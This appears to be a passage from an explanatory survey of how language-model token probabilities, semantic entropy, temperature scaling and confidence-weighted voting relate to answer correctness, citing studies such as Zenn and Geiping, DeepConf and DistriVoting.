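The program divides every raw score by the temperature, T, before applying softmax, so a T above 1 spreads the probability out and a T below 1 concentrates it. With two options, a T of 4 would turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.76 and 0.9999 into 0.91, which keeps their order but makes the difference large enough to see.

Temperature also affects the semantic entropy measured from a set of samples, because it changes how likely each meaning is to be sampled. If one meaning has a probability of 0.99, all ten samples will share it about 90% of the time, giving a measured entropy of zero. If its probability is 0.76, this will happen only about 6% of the time.

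Kuhn and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and others have used 1. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, instead fit one temperature for each model and set of questions, using separate questions with known answers. They adjust it to give the tokens of the known answers the best probabilities, without using any information about which wordings mean the same thing. These are the AUROCs of semantic entropy for Qwen 2.5 7B, with the share of the ten samples in each group as its probability:

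| Questions | Temperature of 1 | Temperature of 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD (reading a passage) | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Fitting the temperature clearly helped on SQuAD, but on the other two sets a temperature of 0.5 did nearly as well. When Lamb and colleagues calculated the groups' shares from token probabilities instead of counts, the fitted temperature did slightly worse than 0.5 on Natural Questions (0.737 against 0.745).

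They report larger gains when the model's final answer comes from its most probable group, with an AUROC of 0.780 on SQuAD. But that test counts an answer as right if any of up to four samples from the group is right. The final answers also change with the temperature, so the methods are no longer compared on the same answers. In the table above, the model always writes the final answer by choosing the most probable token at each step.

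Two more elaborate methods, one that sets a different temperature for every token, mostly did worse than a single temperature. Lamb and colleagues think these methods adapt too closely to filler words, which are common but carry little meaning. This is another sign that good token probabilities don't automatically produce good probabilities for meanings.

Dixon makes a similar point about grouping phrases by meaning. In the medical example, the phrases for an urgent case have a combined probability of 0.60, but the chance that the patient's case is urgent might be 0.51. The combined probability still measures how likely the model is to produce a phrase with that meaning, so anyone who wants to use it as the chance of being right has to check it against real outcomes.

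### Confident errors

All these methods rely on models being less certain when they are wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model is wrong but no less certain, even though it knows the answer. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave exactly the right answer six times, once by choosing the most probable tokens and five times by sampling.

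Simhi and colleagues then asked the same questions in different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob answers questions from his friend Alice, and the prompt contains a few spelling mistakes. The models now got some of the questions wrong. The researchers measured the models' certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

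Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the cut-off for certainty, under both semantic entropy and the token measures. The problem was worse after instruction tuning. In the child setting, about 20% of the wrong answers from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. The wrong answers from Gemma 2 27B scored at least as high for certainty as those from Gemma 2 9B.

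Any imperfect score will put some errors above the cut-off, so the percentages alone don't show that these errors are special. Better evidence is that the same questions produced confident errors in both settings more often than chance would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Simhi and colleagues found that 27% of the questions with confident errors in either setting had them in both, compared with less than 4% for equally large random selections of wrong answers. When they measured confidence with semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3%.

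It is less clear whether the models really "knew" the answers. In the prompt about Alice and Bob, Bob is the weaker student and only needs to pass, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction of what he would write. The child's prompt doesn't have this problem, but the models still made confident errors with it. Simhi and colleagues also removed between 10% and 45% of the errors because they might have been synonyms of the right answer, so it is unlikely that many of the rest were good answers in unexpected words.

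Grouping answers by meaning can't correct a high score for a wrong answer. Adding the probabilities of synonyms can only raise an answer's score, and claim-conditioned probability is never lower than the word's raw probability. If all ten sampled answers have the same wrong meaning, semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible uncertainty. Variation in wording can explain false alarms, in which a good answer gets a low score, but not high scores for wrong answers.

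Grouping wordings that share a meaning can also help catch other errors. Once good answers no longer score low because of their wording, a user can set a stricter cut-off without flagging so many good answers. Fadeeva and colleagues found some false claims this way that raw probability had missed. But if the model gives a wrong answer as high a score as the right ones, no cut-off can separate them.

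## Mathematics, code and exam questions: whether likelier answers are more often right

A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of tokens, and two correct solutions may have little in common except the final answer. That answer is easy to check, so such problems are a good test of sequence probability. Zenn and Geiping tested 14 open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, none larger than about eight billion parameters, on six sets of questions: competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), medical exams (MedQA), other exam subjects (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval). Whether likelier answers were more often right depended on which answers they compared.

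### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Example | Are likelier answers more often right? |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions | A model answers 500 different problems once each | Usually |
| Across answers to one question | A model answers the same problem 32 times | Not on average, except on MATH500 |
| Across settings of a method | A model chooses among the top 8 tokens instead of the top 32 | About as often as not |
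| Across methods | A model's most probable answer out of 32 competes with an ordinary sample | Not reliably |

The last two comparisons involve eight decoding methods, which are ways of turning a model's probabilities into text. Four work one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling favours the likelier tokens, and the other three exclude unlikely ones. Beam search and best-of-N search for a single highly probable answer. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the most probable. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC are designed to draw whole answers in proportion to their sequence probability raised to a power.

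### Comparing different questions

Across questions, more probable answers were usually more often correct. This relation was strongest on MATH500 and hardly depended on the decoding method. It held for post-trained models on nearly all the question sets. Results for base models were more mixed, and on IFEval their more probable answers were consistently worse.

A plausible reason for the IFEval result is that the instructions require unusual text. For example, if an answer must be entirely in capital letters, a base model may assign much higher probability to ordinary lower-case text, which breaks the rule. Zenn and Geiping similarly suggest that base models have seen too few examples of people following instructions.

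The correlations overstate how closely log-probability is related to correctness in single answers, because Zenn and Geiping calculated most of them from the averages of ten groups of answers, sorted by log-probability. If accuracy rose in even steps from 41% in the least probable group to 59% in the most probable, and the groups' average log-probabilities were evenly spaced, the correlation between the averages would be 1. The correlation over single answers would be only about 0.11, and a right answer would have a higher log-probability than a wrong one about 57% of the time. Ten points are also so few that, even if log-probability and accuracy were unrelated, the correlation would be above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. Spearman correlations over single answers showed the same overall pattern but were less extreme, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their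 size.

The link between probability and correctness was also stronger where accuracy was higher. Across combinations of model, method and question set, the correlation between the two was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones, taking the strength of the link against accuracy. But results cluster by question set, so these figures mostly reflect differences between six sets, and MATH500 may differ from the others in more than accuracy.

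If the pattern holds, a model that learns from its own most probable answers needs to be fairly accurate already, or the training will reinforce its mistakes. Zenn and Geiping tried this kind of training on Qwen3 base models and found that it often helped on MATH500 but had mixed results elsewhere.

### Comparing answers to the same question

For the second comparison, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question and calculated a separate correlation for each question. The correlations were spread about evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a clearly positive average. They tended to be higher for questions the model usually got right, though with a lot of variation.

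This is compatible with the positive result across questions, because a model tends to be more certain and more accurate on easy questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.95 if there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions. But it can't help choose between answers to the same question, because they all get the same score.

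The two comparisons therefore have different uses. A company deciding which of a model's answers to a thousand customers a person should check is comparing answers to different questions. A program that generates ten answers and has to return one is comparing answers to the same question, and a high AUROC over a whole test is weak evidence of how well it will choose.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested four scores on nine models with between 2 and 123 billion parameters. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one scored higher. With average log-probability as the score, this happened 59.0% of the time. It happened 62.3% of the time when they asked the model whether its answer was right and used the probability of "1" for yes as the score. The best-calibrated score, for which the model wrote 0 or 1, had the lowest rate, at 52.2%.

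A result of 59% is low, but it is better than the zero average that Zenn and Geiping found on most of their question sets. Length may account for part of the difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues divided by length, while Zenn and Geiping used the total log-probability for this comparison. (They tried dividing by length in their other three comparisons, and their conclusions stayed the same.)

Dividing a program's total log-probability by its length can matter a great deal when choosing among generated programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, and tested ways to choose one program from up to 100 attempts at the same problem. For a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions, choosing the program with the highest average log-probability beat a random choice by 11.6 percentage points on average.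 For the original version, the gain was over two points smaller, and choosing the highest total log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

### Changing how the model writes

Users can usually make a model's answers more probable by changing a setting, such as lowering the temperature. Zenn and Geiping found that these changes nearly always raised the probability of the answers but lowered accuracy about as often as they raised it. No setting worked well across all models and question sets.

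Switching decoding methods was no more reliable. Zenn and Geiping compared each method, at its best setting, with sampling at a temperature of 0.25. Many methods produced answers that were both more probable and more accurate for some models and question sets, especially on MATH500, but none did so consistently. The two power methods reliably found more probable answers, but these were not always more accurate. Beam search mostly produced less probable and less accurate answers, perhaps because the version they used divides each answer's score by its length and produced very long answers.

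Power sampling can also favor an opening with few continuations over a more probable opening with many, because it weighs the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, and another has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. Each full answer with the first opening has a probability of 0.06, and the only answer with the second has a probability of 0.4. If power sampling raises these probabilities to the fourth power, it picks the second opening 99.5% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the same power, picks the first opening 84% of the time.

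### Voting with and without probability

A common way to use several answers to one question is to take the most frequent final answer, which researchers call self-consistency. Probability could improve the vote by giving likelier solutions more weight. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems:

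| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One solution, most probable token at each step | 56.5% |
| Vote weighted by sequence probability | 59.9% |
| Vote weighted by the geometric mean of the token probabilities | 74.1% |
| Majority vote without weights | 74.4% |

Weighting solutions by sequence probability did badly, probably in large part because it favors shorter solutions. If two solutions both have an average log-probability of −0.2 per token, but one has 100 tokens and the other 120, the shorter one gets about 55 times the weight. The geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids this, but Wang and colleagues found that its values were so similar for all the solutions to a problem that weighting by it made almost no difference.

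Majority voting also mostly beat probability-weighted voting in Zenn and Geiping's tests of Qwen3 models with low-temperature sampling. They attribute this to the lack of any consistent relation between probability and correctness among answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues improved accuracy by exaggerating the small differences between answers' scores. They applied softmax to the scores for each question's answers, with a temperature tuned on separate questions, and used the results to weight the votes. With ten answers per question, weighting by average log-probability improved accuracy by 0.8% relative to majority voting, which needed 14.6 answers on average to do as well. This gain is about what one would expect from a score that is higher for the right answer in 59% of pairs.

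Agreement among the answers is a measure of confidence, and Müller and colleagues found it well calibrated in their tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The level of agreement correlated positively with whether the majority was right in all twelve combinations tested, but the correlation was never above 0.6. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time.

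### What ambiguity could explain

Zenn and Geiping didn't measure how many correct solutions each problem has, so their study can't show how much of the pattern is due to ambiguity. Ambiguity could well explain why probability is such a weak guide for choosing between answers to the same question. Suppose a solution contains 100 choices between two equally good wordings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and one step at which the right token has a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. At a sampling temperature of 0.25, which Zenn and Geiping used, a right solution will have a higher sequence probability than a wrong one only about 54 times in 100, and the two will tie about 7 times in 100. The harmless differences in wording vary the total far more than the mistake does. Without them, the right solution would always have the higher probability.

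The low temperature adds a problem unrelated to ambiguity. At a temperature of 0.25, a wrong token with a probability before scaling of 0.05, against 0.95 for the right one, appears only about once in 130,000 attempts, while one with 0.4 against 0.6 appears about once in six. The model's wrong solutions therefore come mostly from steps where the wrong token was nearly as probable as the right one, or more so, and probability is worst at detecting these mistakes.

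If the wrong token is more probable, most solutions are wrong and the few right ones have lower probabilities, so the correlation is negative. Such questions could cancel out those the model usually gets right, which would fit both the average correlation of zero and the higher correlations on questions the model gets right more often. Ambiguity doesn't predict that correlations rise with accuracy, since a problem has the same correct solutions however well a model solves it.

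The differences between the question sets don't closely match differences in ambiguity either. A programming problem has many correct programs, while a multiple-choice question has one correct letter, although the model can explain its choice in many ways. Yet in Zenn and Geiping's example with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the correlations across questions were positive for programming and for the three multiple-choice sets.

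### Selecting solutions by confidence

Some recent methods get larger gains from a model's probabilities by discarding doubtful solutions before the vote. The best known is DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, developed for models that write long reasoning before they answer. Its confidence score for one step uses the k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

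This looks like a negative average log-probability, which would be low when the model is certain. But it averages over the options at one step, not over the tokens of the text, so it is high when the model is certain. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with very large negative logarithms. Some invented distributions with k = 4 show how this works:

| Four most probable tokens | Confidence C | Entropy | Log-probability of the top token |
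|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 6.91 | 0.003 | −0.0003 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 4.95 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.46 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

C measures how peaked the distribution is and doesn't depend on which token the model wrote. In the third row, C is 3.46 whether the model writes the token with probability 0.97 or one with probability 0.01. Entropy has the same weakness, but it differs from C when there are two likely options. The second row is less certain than the third by entropy and log-probability but more certain by C, because all the options other than the top two are so improbable. C therefore penalizes a solution less for a choice between two good words, although it doesn't measure whether the words are good.

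DeepConf averages C over the whole solution or part of it, keeps the solutions with the highest averages, and holds a vote weighted by the same score. Fu and colleagues tested it with 512 solutions per problem on four mathematics competitions and GPQA. These are the average accuracies over 23 combinations of model and test:

| Solutions in the vote | Part of each solution scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
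| All, without weights | None | 83.0% |
| All, weighted | Whole solution | 83.0% |
| Top 90% | Last 2,048 tokens | 83.3% |
| Top 10% | First tenth | 81.9% |
| Top 10% | Whole solution | 83.9% |
| Top 10% | Least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Top 10% | Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

Weighting alone made no difference, as in the earlier studies. Fu and colleagues gained about 1.5 points by scoring the end of each solution and keeping only the top tenth. The beginning of a solution is a poor guide to whether it is right, probably because a model usually starts by restating the problem and planning.

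Individual results differ widely from the averages. On HMMT, a competition with 30 problems, keeping only the tenth of solutions with the highest confidence, measured over the whole solution, raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 84.3%. The same rule lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 92.9% to 80.3%. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where the most confident solutions share a wrong answer. Their best-known result is 99.9% on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 97.0% for majority voting, a difference of about one problem out of 30.

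DeepConf can also save computation by abandoning a solution as soon as its confidence drops too low, and by stopping once the weighted vote for one answer reaches 95%. When Qwen3-32B worked on the 2024 AIME problems, the two together used 67% fewer tokens than majority voting with 512 solutions, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 89.5%. Abandoning doubtful solutions saved about 30%, and stopping the vote early saved the rest. A program could also stop early using unweighted votes.

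The best share of solutions to keep varies widely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Believe Your Model*, found that for Qwen3-8B it ranged from 6% to 96% across five tests. Their method, DistriVoting, chooses the share separately for each question. It uses the same formula as DeepConf and works as follows:

1. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the confidence scores of all solutions to the question.
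2. Keep the solutions that belong to the higher curve.
3. Find the answer that the low-confidence solutions most strongly support, and remove it from the remaining solutions unless it is also their leading answer.
4. Hold a vote within each of several bands of confidence, then a weighted vote among the winners.

A companion method, SelfStepConf, steps in while the model is still writing. When confidence drops sharply from one step to the next, it inserts words that prompt the model to reconsider. With 128 solutions per question, the average accuracies were:

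| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.09% | 73.85% |
| Weighted vote | 73.30% | 74.07% |
| Weighted vote among the top half | 74.75% | 75.22% |
| DistriVoting | 76.95% | 75.99% |
| DistriVoting with SelfStepConf | 77.84% | 76.53% |

These gains of 2.7 to 4.8 points over majority voting are worthwhile, but confidence still separates right from wrong solutions poorly. For the DeepSeek model, using the two bell curves to classify solutions as right or wrong was 60% accurate. Calling every solution right would have been more accurate, since about 69% were. Among the solutions that passed the first filter, confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58. Yang and colleagues also found that the average confidence of the two most common answers on HMMT differed by just 0.022.

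Filtering can still help because a vote doesn't need every solution to be classified correctly. The first filter raised the share of right solutions from 69% to 78%, which is enough to change the result when two answers have similar numbers of votes. The gains are also consistent with Zenn and Geiping's results, because most of these tests are mathematics competitions and MATH500 was the only set on which they found a positive relation among answers to the same question.

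### Long outputs with only one right answer

Tasks with only one correct output rule out ambiguity in the answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, July 2026) presents a set of such tasks called SALT. The tasks include multiplying two matrices, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), predicting a program's output, and working out which statements follow from a set of logical formulas. A program checks that every item in the output, such as a single number in a matrix, matches the correct answer exactly.

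Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks with numerical answers, where no synonym can take probability from the right number, and found that probability often identified errors poorly. This suggests that ambiguity is not the main reason it fails. For many models, the AUROC for telling right items from wrong ones within a single output was between 0.45 and 0.7. Confidence worked better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, when they pooled the lines from all outputs. But pooling again lets differences in difficulty improve the result, because a line from an easy task can outscore one from a hard task.

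The scoring may exaggerate the failure, because it compares items by position. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence but translates all the rest correctly, every later letter is out of place and most count as wrong, even though the model has good reason to be confident in them. Amit and colleagues also tried a looser way of matching items, which changed the results on some tasks. Still, these results are strong evidence that something other than ambiguity causes much of the weakness of token probability.

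For ranking items, the sum of the log-probabilities beat every other score tested, including the confidence that models state in words. Using a sum is less of a problem here than for full solutions because most items are only a few tokens long.

Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions of the same size trained to reason, and also asked the ordinary models to think step by step. On average, reasoning improved the precision of the outputs by 78.2% but made the ranking worse, reducing the AUROC by 23.3%.

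This seems to conflict with Zenn and Geiping's finding that the link between probability and correctness strengthens as accuracy rises, but they scored the whole response, including any working, while Amit and colleagues scored only the final output. Once a model has finished its reasoning, it can give a wrong number as high a probability as a right one, as with the answer letters in Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice tests.
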